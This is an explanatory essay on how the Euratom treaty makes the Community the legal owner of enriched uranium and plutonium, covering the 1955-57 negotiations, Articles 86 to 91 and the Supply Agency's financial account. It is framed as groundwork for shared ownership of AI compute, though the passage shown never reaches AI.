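# Euratom's ownership of nuclear material, its Supply Agency, and what they suggest for shared ownership of AI compute

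## What is Euratom, and which materials does it own?

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is an international organisation through which European states jointly promote and supervise the civil use of nuclear energy. Six governments founded it by a treaty signed in Rome on 25 March 1957, which came into force on 1 January 1958. Its members today are the 27 states of the European Union. Much of the treaty covers research, radiation protection, investment and a common market in nuclear equipment. More unusually, its chapter on property makes the Community, a legal person distinct from the governments and companies within it, the owner of the enriched uranium and plutonium in civil use on its members' territory. A Spanish or Swedish utility pays for its reactor fuel, keeps it on its own site and uses it to make electricity, but Euratom legally owns the fuel throughout.

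### Uranium, enrichment and plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3 per cent is uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, which most reactors depend on. A neutron that hits a uranium-235 nucleus usually splits it, releasing heat and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A power reactor keeps this chain reaction steady, so that each split causes one more on average. A bomb needs a lump of material with so many splittable atoms packed into it that the reaction grows and spreads through it in about a millionth of a second.

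Natural uranium, meaning uranium with the mixture found in nature, can fuel some types of reactor, among them the ones France and Britain built first. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and producing it is the business of enrichment plants. Since the isotopes behave alike chemically, the plants exploit the small difference in weight, nowadays by spinning a uranium gas in centrifuges. A richer stream comes out, and a poorer one, depleted uranium, stays behind as waste. The uranium-235 has to go somewhere, so simple bookkeeping fixes how much raw material a plant needs:

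kilograms of feed per kilogram of product = (p − t) / (f − t)

Here p, f and t are the percentages of uranium-235 in the product, the feed and the depleted waste. If the plant leaves 0.25 per cent in the waste, a kilogram of 4 per cent fuel takes about 8 kilograms of natural uranium. A kilogram at 90 per cent, the usual benchmark for weapons, takes about 195. But by the time uranium reaches 4 per cent, a plant has already done roughly three-quarters of the separating work needed to reach 90 per cent, and the same kind of centrifuge can do the rest.

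Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it, whether or not anyone wants it, when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and decays over some days into plutonium-239. Around 1 per cent of the spent fuel from an ordinary power station is plutonium. Because it is a different element from uranium, a reprocessing plant can dissolve the fuel in acid and extract the plutonium by chemistry. An operator can then blend it into new fuel, and a weapons laboratory can machine it into a bomb core. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate in Vienna, plans its work on the assumption that 8 kilograms could be enough for a first device. One large reactor makes some 200 kilograms a year. (Thorium, another mined metal, offers a third route: in a reactor it turns into uranium-233, which also splits readily.)

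Uranium fuel enriched to 4 per cent cannot cause a nuclear explosion. But governments worry that the plants and skills used to make civil fuel are most of what a weapons programme needs, and that separated plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or weapons with little further work.

### The treaty's three categories

Euratom owns only special fissile materials, one of three categories of nuclear material defined in Article 197 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). *Special fissile materials* are plutonium-239, uranium-233, uranium enriched in either uranium-235 or uranium-233, and any substance that contains one or more of these. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can add other fissile materials by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission. *Source materials* are natural uranium, depleted uranium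 and thorium, whether as metal, alloy, chemical compound or concentrate, and they never count as special fissile materials. *Ores* are those from which uranium or thorium can be obtained and whose average concentration reaches a level set by the Council.

The drafters defined "enriched" by a ratio. Uranium counts as enriched when

(uranium-235 + uranium-233) / uranium-238

exceeds the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in nature, which is about 0.0073. There is no minimum beyond that. Uranium at 1 per cent and uranium at 93 per cent fall into the same category and have the same owner, although only the latter is any use in a bomb. Supplier states have drawn finer lines. In the agreement between Euratom and Canada, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, the special conditions on storage apply to plutonium and to uranium enriched beyond 20 per cent, and the parties must agree them in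 writing.

The words "any substance containing" also cover spent fuel and fresh fuel made by mixing plutonium with depleted uranium. As a result, natural uranium fuel enters a reactor as a source material, which the Community does not own, and becomes Community property as plutonium builds up inside it.

Five examples show how the categories work in practice.

| Material | Treaty category | Owner |
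|---|---|---|
| Mined uranium ore | Ore | Whoever owns it under national law |
| Natural uranium, refined | Source material | Whoever owns it under national law |
| Reactor fuel at 4% uranium-235 | Special fissile material | The Community |
| Plutonium separated from civil spent fuel | Special fissile material | The Community |
| The core of a nuclear warhead | Special fissile material by composition | The state that has the weapon |

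The warhead's core is the exception because the treaty exempts material assigned to defence from safeguards, and therefore from Community ownership. The Community thus owns material past a physical threshold, the natural ratio of isotopes, unless a state uses it for a military purpose.

### Members and institutions

The preamble to the Euratom treaty names the heads of state of Belgium, West Germany, France, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, 1996). These six countries had already pooled their coal and steel industries in 1951, and they signed the treaty creating the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, on the same day as the Euratom treaty. Euratom's membership has grown with the Union's. Britain joined in 1973 and left in January 2020.

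The Commission, Euratom's executive, proposes rules, employs the inspectors and supervises the Supply Agency, which concludes contracts for nuclear materials. The Council takes the main political decisions, some by qualified majority and some only by unanimity. The Court of Justice settles disputes and can annul acts of the Commission and Council. *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, a 1961 article by Mathijsen, a legal adviser to the Community, stressed how far this system went beyond ordinary diplomacy, since the Commission and Council could make rules that bound companies directly, without waiting for national parliaments. The European Parliament has a much smaller role. The Council could change the ownership system itself by a unanimous vote on a Commission proposal, and would only have to consult the Parliament first.

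Euratom at first had its own Commission and Council, and shared only its court and assembly with the other two communities. A 1965 treaty merged the three communities' executives from 1 July 1967. Since then the same Commission in Brussels has acted for both Euratom and what is now the European Union, under two sets of treaties. Euratom still has its own legal personality under Article 184, and the Union's general treaties may not override its rules.

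Even specialists sometimes blur the distinction between the European Union and Euratom. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, writes in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that the European Union "nominally owns" the fissile material. Under Article 86, the owner is the Community (Euratom), which is a separate legal person. The slip is mostly harmless because the same Commission represents both bodies, but only the Community has title, meaning legal ownership as distinct from holding or using the material.

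### Ownership, supply and safeguards

The treaty gives the Community and its bodies three separate powers over nuclear material. They are easy to confuse because they are in neighbouring chapters, refer to one another and overlap in what they cover.

Under the treaty's **ownership** provisions (Articles 86 to 91), the Community has title to all special fissile materials that a member state, person or company produces or imports, so long as the materials are subject to safeguards. It does not have to buy them. *Euratom* (Vassanelli 1969), a law-review study of the Community's powers, points out that title passes at the moment of production or import, even if nobody at the Community knows the material exists. The holder keeps an unlimited right to use and consume the material, subject to the treaty's other obligations. Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else to each member state's property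 law, including natural uranium, reactors, centrifuges and reprocessing plants.

**Supply** (Articles 52 to 76) concerns who may buy from whom. To secure equal access to sources of supply, the Supply Agency has a right of option, which lets it buy material produced in the Community before anyone else, and an exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community. In 2026 the Agency still gives its mission as the "regular and equitable supply" of nuclear materials to all users. Its remit includes ores and source materials, which the Community's title does not cover. Under Article 57, the Agency acquires ownership when it exercises its option over natural uranium, but only the right to use and consume when the uranium is enriched, because the Community already has title to it. Vassanelli mistakenly describes the Agency as the holder of that title. The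 Agency is a separate legal person, and under Article 89 it counts as another undertaking when it trades on its own account.

**Safeguards** (Articles 77 to 85) concern how people use the material. The Commission must satisfy itself that nobody diverts ores, source materials or special fissile materials from their declared use, and that everyone keeps to the supply rules and to any promises the Community has made to outside suppliers. Mathijsen called this "conformity-control", an apt term because inspectors compare what an operator does with what it said it would do. Operators must declare the basic technical features of their plants and keep records. Under rules that applied until July 2025, which EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302* summarises, they reported every flow of material in or out each month and took stock once a year. The current regulation extends the duties to more kinds of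 holder. Inspectors have access at all times to places, data and people, as far as the task requires. If someone refuses them entry, the President of the Court must rule within three days on whether to compel it. The penalties run from a warning, through up to four months under an outside administrator, to the withdrawal of the material itself. The Commission did not withdraw material in any of the eight cases on Mildenstein's list in the NEA bulletin, all between 1990 and 2006. Seven ended in warnings, and in the other the Commission placed a German fuel company under administration.

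The Community has some powers over nuclear material that it does not own. Suppose a European utility buys natural uranium from a mine in Canada. The Supply Agency has to conclude the contract, and the uranium comes under safeguards when it arrives, but the Community does not own it. Once a European plant has enriched it, the Community owns the enriched part, while the depleted remainder stays under national property law. The Community also owns the plutonium that later forms in the reactor, even though no sale has taken place, and its inspectors will expect to find that plutonium in the accounts.

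Article 86 limits Community ownership to material that is subject to safeguards, but safeguards also cover a great deal that the Community does not own. This includes ores, natural uranium, and foreign material that enters for processing and then leaves again. Article 75 places that foreign material under safeguards and expressly exempts it from Community ownership. The safeguards chapter also contains the most severe penalty, withdrawal of the material. This penalty extends to source materials, so the Commission can order a company to surrender uranium that the Community has never owned. When the European Commission (2025) rewrote the inspection rules, it cited as the legal basis, in particular, Articles 77, 78, 79 and 81, which are all in the safeguards chapter.

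Lawyers noticed early that all this makes the Community's title look redundant. Mathijsen wondered what its property right could mean "when all the attributes of property belong to others". Vassanelli accepted that ownership was not a regulatory function, but thought it so closely tied to supply and control that nobody could understand the Community without it. The two positions are compatible, and neither settles whether owning the material gave the Community any control over it that inspection and the purchasing rules did not already provide.

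## Why did six governments agree to common ownership?

The treaty's negotiators were unsure too. They bargained from June 1955 to February 1957, and five weeks before the end the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, still told the French prime minister that it made no difference whether Euratom had title to the material. He then agreed to Euratom ownership. The French government, the Americans and the German opposition all wanted it, for different reasons, and the Germans who disliked it obtained terms that left holders free to use the material.

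### Unequal partners

Skogmar (1999), in *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*, puts the French nuclear programme of the time at about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's. France was still far ahead of its five partners. It had its own uranium and reactors that turned some of it into plutonium, and from late 1954 a few officials were quietly preparing for a bomb. But France had no enrichment plant, and in February 1955 Britain refused to help build one because Washington objected.

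The occupying powers had forbidden West Germany any significant nuclear activity until 1955. It had no known uranium, and Adenauer had promised his allies not to make atomic weapons on German territory. Belgium ruled the Congo, whose mines had produced most of the uranium available to the West. That uranium had gone to America and Britain under secret agreements. Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had less at stake in atomic energy and more in trade.

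All six governments feared another failure like that of August 1954, when the French parliament rejected a treaty for a joint European army, the European Defence Community, partly because influential people in France thought it would rule out French nuclear weapons. Jean Monnet, the French official who then ran the Coal and Steel Community, proposed pooling atomic energy next, because its potential seemed great and hardly anyone had vested interests in it yet. In June 1955 the six foreign ministers met at Messina in Sicily and set up a committee under Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, to study both an atomic community and a common market. The French wanted the atomic community but feared the market, while the Germans, the Dutch and the Belgians cared more about the market, so each side had to accept both projects to get the one it wanted.

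### Armand's monopoly

Louis Armand, who directed industrial applications at the French atomic energy commissariat, chaired the nuclear subcommittee. He proposed a common enrichment plant and a supply agency with a monopoly over nuclear materials. The subcommittee's report left out military uses to avoid upsetting opinion in the member states. The German delegation refused to vote for the report, but Armand submitted it anyway on 5 November 1955. The text is available as *Rapport de la commission de l'énergie nucléaire* (1955) in CVCE, the University of Luxembourg's archive on European integration.

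In public, the French delegation defended the monopoly as the surest way to give every member access to fissile material without discrimination and to check how it was used. Without effective checks, it added, the Americans would either refuse to cooperate or insist on inspecting everything themselves. But according to Deschamps, in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French mainly wanted to prevent an independent German atomic industry and to secure enough cheap fuel for their own plants. There is good documentary evidence for the first of these motives. Segers, in *Zwischen Pax Americana und Pakt Atomica*, a study of German-American relations during the talks, quotes a French foreign ministry note of 14 April 1955. Its author recommended a joint body as a long-term way to stop Germany from pursuing atomic energy by itself, and thought limited cooperation might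 meanwhile profit industrialists in both countries.

Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, saw Euratom as an attempt to bind German industry to French habits of state direction, just when the free market had produced Germany's economic miracle. German industry agreed with him and doubted it had much to learn from the French. Franz Josef Strauss, who became minister for atomic affairs in October 1955, wanted to leave nuclear material in private hands and deal directly with the Americans and the British. He told officials in Washington that without Britain, Euratom would consist of five blind men and a half-blind one, the last being France.

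According to Skogmar, Strauss admitted in private that he also wanted to keep open the possibility of German nuclear weapons. A loose, commercial arrangement suited that aim better than a monopoly. Spaak thought Strauss objected most to the prospect of a privileged position for France. Strauss could have opposed a common buyer for all these reasons, both because he believed in markets and because he resented a rule that would bind Germany more tightly than France.

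### Ownership as a barrier to national bombs

Ownership became a public cause on 18 January 1956, when the Action Committee for the United States of Europe adopted a resolution on Euratom. The committee, which Monnet had formed, was a group of party and trade union leaders from the six countries. It called for a Euratom that would hold a purchase monopoly, own all nuclear fuels and serve only peaceful purposes. Ownership had a broader purpose here than in the French proposals. If a single body owned all the fuel in the six countries and could release it only for peaceful use, no member, including France, could build its own bomb.

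This attracted the German Social Democrats, the main opposition party in Bonn. They had opposed the defence community and wanted to rule out national nuclear weapons for both Germany and France. Common ownership was their condition for supporting Euratom. Their votes would be useful when the treaty came before the German parliament, and Monnet had learned from the defence community's collapse that agreement among governments was not enough.

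The ban on weapons was soon dropped. The ministers broadly accepted at a meeting in Brussels in February 1956 that France would not give up the right to make them, and in July the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, assured parliament that Euratom would not obstruct the military programme. The deputies then voted for Euratom by 332 to 181. The demand for common ownership remained, although without the ban it would not be a barrier to national bombs.

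Belgian objections were mainly about uranium. CVCE records that *La Libre Belgique*, a Brussels daily, attacked the Action Committee's plan within a fortnight, citing the Congo's stocks. In March a Belgian senator, Paul Struye, insisted that Belgium must not lose its preferential arrangements over Congolese ore by joining Euratom. An agreement of June 1955 let the Americans keep most of the uranium in exchange for giving Belgium easier access to American nuclear technology than its neighbours had. Belgium risked having to share both the ore and this access if a supranational body did the buying.

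Spaak was in an awkward position because he was both Belgium's foreign minister and the chairman of the talks. He offered to give up some of the privileges if it would help, and in July 1956 Washington amended the agreement so that a European group could take over Belgium's rights and duties. Skogmar doubts that this swayed anyone. New deposits were turning up elsewhere, and the best of the Congo ore had probably already gone to America and Britain.

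### The Spaak Report: a monopoly, with leasing

The heads of delegation presented their conclusions on 21 April 1956 in the Comité intergouvernemental's *Rapport des chefs de délégation aux ministres des Affaires étrangères* (1956), usually called the Spaak Report. According to Skogmar, Euratom would have a monopoly on buying and selling fissile materials in the six countries and their overseas territories, so producers would have to sell to it and users would have to buy from it. A few exceptions protected members' existing agreements with outside suppliers. The Germans also obtained an escape clause that let users buy abroad if the agency could not meet their demand. The six countries' only known uranium was in France and Belgium's colony, and the Germans did not want to depend on a body that might supply them last.

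The French had asked for permanent Community ownership, but the report outlined a system of leasing instead. The agency would keep title to the material it leased out, but it would not automatically own everything that an enrichment plant or reactor produced. The Germans objected to ownership partly on principle and partly because they expected it to bring inspectors, some of whom might try to learn German industrial secrets.

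Segers writes that the report left the question of the monopoly open. This is hard to reconcile with the detailed scheme Skogmar sets out, but it is a fair description of the politics, because the report did not bind the governments and the German delegation was still resisting the monopoly when the foreign ministers met in Venice on 29 and 30 May. The ministers nevertheless accepted the report as the basis for drafting two treaties.

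### What the Americans asked for, and the model they had in mind

The American government intervened a few days before the Venice meeting. It had mostly kept out of sight because its heavy pressure for the defence community had backfired in Paris. But John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, thought the Spaak Report gave Euratom too little control over fuel. On 24 May 1956 he sent instructions to American embassies in the six capitals and London, and diplomats began delivering the message the next day. If Euratom did not own the fuel, Dulles wrote, it must have authority over it "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel". He also objected to the escape clause, because letting members buy outside Euratom seemed "to strike at heart of Euratom concept". According to Skogmar, this tight control of property and supply was the Americans' only condition for cooperating with Euratom.

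On 25 May, an American diplomat in Luxembourg read the telegram aloud to two officials, who took notes. According to their record, CVCE's *Note relative à la position des États-Unis concernant Euratom* (1956), the Americans wanted Euratom to have exclusive ownership or, failing that, a formula that achieved the same object. The officials added in brackets that they took this object to be effective control. Without either, the United States would have to reconsider its position. The diplomat said the notes would be "awfully useful" to Joseph Bech, Luxembourg's prime minister, who was about to leave for Venice.

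Dulles cared most about tying West Germany to its western neighbours, so that no future government in Bonn would be tempted to accept neutrality in exchange for reunification. He was also thinking about the plutonium that every power reactor would make, and told Strauss in May that one large, responsible organisation could police it better than a separate arrangement for each country. When Strauss complained of socialism, Dulles replied that there was no reason for Euratom to be socialistic. In February President Eisenhower had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for reactors abroad, and Dulles let it be known that a genuine community would get more generous treatment than its members would separately.

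Americans found public ownership of nuclear fuel natural because the United States already had it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency, the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including plutonium and uranium enriched in uranium-235. In 1954 Congress allowed private firms to build reactors and hold enriched uranium under licence, but the government kept title and leased them the fuel. Mathijsen, the Euratom legal adviser, attributed the treaty's ownership rule largely to this climate of opinion. He recalled that when the treaty was drafted, private ownership of such material seemed unacceptable, and governments owned it everywhere else.

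There was also no international system to copy. A Council of Europe report of October 1956 noted that each national government still ran its own security controls on its own territory. Legal drafters who wanted to keep nuclear fuel out of bombs had little to work from except the American example.

The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, April 28, 1956* (1956) shows how Monnet hoped to bring the American system to Europe. He proposed to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman (no relation of the German minister), that the United States sell material to Euratom, which would lease it to individual users, public or private, but never to countries. If a user diverted any, Euratom could take the matter to a European court whose decisions bound national ones. Lewis Strauss thought the court satisfactory. On ownership he said only that Washington could not put European industry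 in a better position than American industry. American firms could not own their fuel, so he presumably did not want European firms to own theirs. Although his own agency owned all the fissile material in the United States, he then asked whether Euratom might mean the "socialization" of atomic industry in Europe. Monnet assured him that it would not.

The comparison with the AEC was weaker than it looked. The American government owned fuel that it had paid to enrich in its own plants. Euratom had no such plants, so the treaty would make it the owner of material that others had produced or paid for. In August 1964 Congress passed the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act, which ended compulsory government ownership and let utilities buy their fuel. Licensing, accounting and inspections continued much as before. This is fairly strong evidence that a government can police civil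 fuel within its borders without owning it, but the European treaty was already seven years old when the Act passed.

### The deal of November 1956

The German government held out through the summer. On 24 September Max Kohnstamm, Monnet's adviser, reported that every delegation except the German one supported the supply system and the ownership rule. Five days later Strauss told the French that he rejected both. But at Kohnstamm's prompting, Franz Etzel, a German vice-president of the Coal and Steel Community, had already written to Adenauer to recommend accepting the French position on both. In October Adenauer moved Strauss to the defence ministry, and he told the American ambassador that Strauss was now busy with other things.

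By 3 November the German cabinet had agreed to a monopoly, on two conditions. The monopoly had to be reviewed after four years and would need a qualified majority to continue. Users also had to be free to buy elsewhere if Euratom could not supply them, or if its prices and terms were abusive compared with those of other sources.

Adenauer took these terms to Paris on 6 November, at the height of the Suez crisis. British and French troops had landed in Egypt, the Soviet government was hinting at nuclear attack, and the Americans were refusing to support their allies. During the talks the British prime minister telephoned to say that he had accepted a ceasefire. The French foreign minister remembered Adenauer telling Mollet, "And now we must make Europe." The two leaders approved their experts' compromise without objection. Adenauer accepted the monopoly, Mollet accepted the exceptions and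 a somewhat weaker version of the reviews, and both agreed to finish the atomic and common market treaties together. On the military side, Adenauer gave up the German demand that inspectors see everything. The two leaders left the question of ownership open.

Segers argues that Adenauer's reasons had no direct connection with Euratom's merits. He had lost confidence in American protection, wanted a stronger Europe, and had told his cabinet in October that Euratom was the quickest route to being able to make nuclear weapons. Skogmar gives more weight to steady American pressure, which deprived Strauss and the industrialists of the separate deal with Washington they had hoped for. Both accounts can be right. The cabinet had accepted the monopoly before the Soviet threats arrived, so the events of 6 November explain the speed of the agreement better than its contents. Nobody seems to have changed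 his mind about the monopoly. The American embassy in Bonn reported in January 1957 that the Germans had "by no means been persuaded" it was in their interest.

### Ten years of preference, and a disagreement about title

A week after the summit, Mollet wrote to Adenauer to press for ownership on the American model. His government argued that the Americans would supply fissile material more readily if Euratom owned it, because they wanted assurance that it would be used only for peaceful purposes.

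Then the French delegation made things harder for itself. On 13 and 14 December 1956, as Deschamps recounts, it asked for a guaranteed preferential supply of fissile materials for France for ten years, to meet the needs of its existing programme. This was an open exception to equality among members, from the government that had presented the monopoly as a guarantee of equal access. The others objected, the Germans most of all. The French answered that Community ownership and the monopoly were fundamental and not negotiable. To break the deadlock, they said they would accept three exceptions to the monopoly. A member could buy from a country outside the Community if what Euratom supplied was

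- insufficient in quantity,
- too expensive, or
- on different terms from those on the world market.

Mollet had already conceded much of this in November, when he agreed that members could buy elsewhere if Euratom could not supply enough or charged too much. But the December episode confirmed the German suspicion that France intended to get priority.

Adenauer answered Mollet's letter two months later, on 14 January 1957. He conceded that Euratom would need large amounts of American material and that the Americans might prefer the Community to have title. He therefore suggested that the six work together to persuade Washington that title was irrelevant. A note written six days later, now among Monnet's American papers, gave him some support. According to the catalogue entry for the Wilson Center's *Note on the Control System and the Powers of the Commission* (1957), the Commission already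 had enough power under the draft to ensure effective control.

### Three arguments and a puzzle

On 1 February 1957 the secretariat of the Euratom negotiating group listed three arguments for Community ownership in a two-page summary of the dispute, CVCE's *Note sur la propriété des matières fissiles dans l'Euratom* (1957).

The most common argument was that Euratom could deal with the Americans and the British on better terms if it based its controls on property, as they did at home and abroad. Above all, it could persuade the Americans to rely on its inspectors instead of sending their own. The Americans agreed to this in 1958. The second argument was about votes, since the German Social Democrats would back Euratom only if it included common ownership. The secretariat called this condition ideological.

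It thought the third argument was perhaps the strongest. The treaty's inspection rules suited the technology of 1957, but technical progress was likely to change conditions quickly. The rules might then become useless, and the six would have to negotiate new ones. If the Community owned the material, it would have a legal basis for controlling it whatever the technology. Inspection rules have to say what inspectors may look at, so they may not cover a new kind of plant, but the Community would still own the plutonium in it.

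This is a good argument for ownership in general, but it is less convincing for the kind of ownership the six governments finally agreed to. An owner can normally control a thing because he can forbid others to use it or demand it back. The treaty gave holders an unlimited right to use the material, subject to obligations set out elsewhere in the treaty. If the inspection rules failed, the Community would still own the material, but ownership alone would probably give it little control over how the material was used.

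The secretariat also saw that ownership would have some strange results if a member made weapons. A nuclear explosion would destroy Community property, and the Community would be entitled to compensation. Bombs in a French arsenal would contain Community property, which would leave the Community's control as soon as the armed forces deployed the bombs. The secretariat gave the French delegation some credit for defending ownership so vigorously, since France was the member most likely to face these difficulties.

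The final text avoids the puzzle through the defence exemption, which takes such material out of safeguards and so out of Community ownership. The secretariat's note had intended ownership to support control if the inspection system failed. The treaty reversed that reasoning by limiting ownership to material covered by the inspection system.

The secretariat expected the choice to need little redrafting. The text had always allowed the Community either to sell fissile material or to lease it, so adding one article stating that the Community owned it would be enough. After twenty months of argument, the practical difference between the two positions had become rather small.

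### What Germany got in Paris

Spaak went to Washington on 8 February to make sure that nothing in the draft would prevent American cooperation. Dulles was a little worried about the property rules, but he did not insist. He indicated that the Americans could work with Euratom without common ownership, although "we would certainly be happier" with it. His adviser Gerard Smith acknowledged that Washington had never made ownership an absolute condition, and the May message had indeed allowed for an equivalent. By February the Americans had also accepted the exceptions to the monopoly that Dulles had objected to in May. Segers describes exclusive ownership as an American condition for supplying fissile material, and the French argued as if it were one, but Smith's statement suggests it was a strong preference.

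So Adenauer could probably have refused common ownership without losing the American fuel, but he would have risked losing French support, and perhaps the common market with it. After much hesitation, he accepted common ownership at the conference of heads of government in Paris on 19 and 20 February 1957, despite criticism from his own cabinet and the nuclear industry.

He obtained two concessions in return. Ownership would cover only special fissile materials, which left out natural uranium, and member states, companies and individuals would have an unlimited right to use and consume the material they lawfully held. The second concession became Article 87, which makes that right subject to the holder's obligations under the treaty, in particular safeguards, health protection and the Supply Agency's right of option.

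This met most of the objections Erhard and Strauss had raised in public. A German company that had lawfully acquired enriched uranium would not need anyone's permission to use it as fuel, or have to show that it deserved a share. The terms were arguably better than the leasing scheme in the Spaak Report, since a lessor can charge rent, set a time limit and restrict use. But they did not remove the monopoly or give Germany equality with France, whose military sites would stay closed to inspectors.

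The French government got the principle it had called non-negotiable, but not the ten years of preference or a firm promise of a common enrichment plant. The six governments signed the treaty on 25 March. In July the German and French parliaments ratified it by large majorities, and the German Social Democrats voted in favour.

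## What does the Community own if others hold and use the material?

The bargain of February 1957 became six short articles, 86 to 91. They leave the Community with little of what people normally mean by ownership. It has no right to burn the fuel or earn anything from it, and it doesn't gain or lose money when the price changes. Its title has some legal effects, but they matter mainly when a holder goes bankrupt, material leaves Europe or governments negotiate treaties.

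### The treaty text, article by article

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* first makes special fissile materials the property of the Community, without qualification. It then extends this right to any such material that a member state, a person or an undertaking produces or imports, provided the material is under safeguards. An undertaking is a business or institution that does nuclear work in the member states' territories. The article does not require payment, delivery or registration for the Community to own the material.

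Article 87 gives holders of the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. The right has to include consumption because a reactor uses up its fuel. It applies only to material that has "properly come" into the holder's possession, so a thief does not acquire it. The ownership chapter itself does not restrict what a holder may do with the fuel; the obligations that qualify the right, such as safeguards, come from other chapters.

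Articles 88 and 89 create a financial account between the Community and the holders, and assign changes in value to the holders. Article 90 allows the Council to adjust the chapter "where new circumstances so require". A member state or the Commission can request a change, but the Council can act only on a proposal from the Commission, and it must be unanimous. The Commission has to examine a member state's request but need not turn it into a proposal. A single government therefore cannot abolish the Community's title or strengthen its rights on its own.

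Article 91 leaves ownership of everything else to national law. Strictly, then, the Community owns the enriched uranium in a Spanish reactor's fuel rod, while Spanish law determines who owns the metal tube around it.

### Who has each part of ownership

Lawyers often divide ownership into separate rights and burdens, because different people can hold them. A tenant occupies a flat, for example, while the landlord collects the rent and can sell the building. The Euratom chapter divides them as follows.

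| Part of ownership | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Possession | The holder |
| Use | The holder, subject to the treaty's other obligations |
| Consumption | The holder, on the same terms |
| Income | The holder, who keeps what the electricity earns |
| Risk of loss, chance of gain | The holder |
| Sale | The holder can pass on the right of use and consumption under the supply rules, but not the Community's title |
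| Exclusion of others | Mostly the holder, though the Community's title keeps creditors away |
| Recovery | The Community, in narrow circumstances |

Mathijsen, the Euratom legal adviser, considered the limit on sale the most important consequence of the Community's ownership. Holders cannot transfer ownership of the material because they do not own it. This makes little difference in ordinary trade between European companies, because the Supply Agency concludes the contract and the buyer gets the right to use and consume the fuel, which is all a power station needs.

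Ownership could make more difference if someone sent material abroad without authority. Mathijsen thought Euratom could then reclaim the material as its owner. The Community's inspectors cannot follow a shipment to another continent, but as owner it could at least bring a claim in a foreign court. The claim's success would depend on whether that court recognised a title the Community had acquired automatically and without paying.

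Mathijsen also pointed to a rule that limits what creditors can do. Under the protocol on the Community's privileges and immunities, no authority may take administrative or legal measures of constraint against the Community's property without the permission of the Court of Justice. If a utility failed while holding enriched uranium, its bank might be able to seize the turbines in the usual way, but it would need the Court's permission to seize the uranium. The uranium would not have this protection if the utility held title to it.

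The Community's title does much less to control the holder. Inspectors can enter a plant under the safeguards chapter, and could do so even if the operator owned the fuel. The same chapter lets the Commission withdraw material as a penalty. According to Mathijsen, a national authority checks that the Commission's order is authentic, and the Commission then asks the competent local bodies to enforce it under national law. This power does not depend on title, since the order can also cover natural uranium, which the Community does not own.

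An early problem with leasing American fuel further weakened the idea of ownership. In 1961, when Mathijsen was writing, leasing the fuel cost Europeans less than buying it. But Article 86 seemed to rule out leases, because the Community could not own what the lessor still owned. Mathijsen argued that the drafters could not have intended such an expensive result. In his view, the Community's ownership was administrative, and another party could have property rights in the same material. This was a sensible way to get the fuel, but it meant giving up exclusive rights to the material, which are usually the first thing an owner expects.

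### An account that balances at zero

Automatic ownership could easily look like expropriation, because a utility pays a foreign supplier for fuel and the Community becomes the fuel's owner at the border without paying for it. Article 88 deals with this by requiring the Supply Agency to keep a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account in the Community's name, and Article 89 sets out what is entered in it.

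Suppose a utility imports 20 tonnes of enriched fuel at €2,500 a kilogram, for a total of €50 million. The Agency credits the utility and debits the Community for that amount because the Community acquires the fuel. It also makes the opposite entries because the Community leaves the fuel with the utility.

| Event | Utility (€ million) | Community (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The Community acquires title | +50 | −50 |
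| The fuel stays with the utility | −50 | +50 |
| Balance | 0 | 0 |

Either side may demand immediate payment of a balance, but here there is none. The utility has paid its supplier €50 million, and the Community has spent nothing.

Now let the price fall, so that the same fuel is worth €40 million. If the Agency reduced only the second pair of entries, the utility would owe 40 and be due 50, and the Community would be €10 million out of pocket. Article 89(2) forbids that. The Agency must express changes in value in such a way that the Community neither gains nor loses. It can do so by restating both pairs at the new value V:

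utility's balance = V − V = 0

The utility's gain or loss is the fuel's current value minus what the utility paid, which here is €40 million − €50 million = −€10 million. If the price had risen by €10 million instead, the utility would have kept the gain.

The entries no longer cancel out if the utility returns the fuel. Article 89 then requires another credit to the utility, so at the lower price the Community would owe it €40 million. Unlike someone who lends out a car, the Community would have to pay the full current value to get its own property back, much as a buyer would. The two articles have no separate rule for fuel that the Commission withdraws as a penalty, so it is unclear whether an offender could claim the money too.

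If the utility keeps the fuel, the reactor uses up most of the uranium-235 over the next few years. The holder bears this fall in value as well, but gets the electricity. About 1 per cent of the 20 tonnes of spent fuel, or some 200 kilograms, is plutonium, which is enough for 25 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms each. The utility has produced this plutonium, so the Community becomes its owner and the Agency makes a new pair of entries. If the plutonium were worth €5 million, the utility would get a credit of 5 and a debit of 5, and no money would change hands. Plutonium in spent fuel may have no market value, and it costs money to extract or store. The holder would again bear any loss in its value.

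### Ruling 1/78 and the British reaction

In 1978 the Court of Justice considered for the first time how the Community's powers over nuclear material affected treaties with outside countries. Governments were negotiating a convention at the IAEA on physical protection, which means guarding nuclear material against theft and sabotage with measures such as fences, guards and secure lorries. They regarded this as a matter for their own police.

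Article 103 of the Euratom treaty requires member states to show the Commission their draft nuclear agreements, and lets them ask the European Court of Justice for a ruling if the Commission objects. The Belgian government asked for a ruling on 7 June 1978. The central question in the case, reported as *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency on the Physical Protection* (1978), was whether the Community could conclude international agreements on a subject if it could legislate on that subject internally. On 14 November the Court ruled that member states could not join the convention without the Community.

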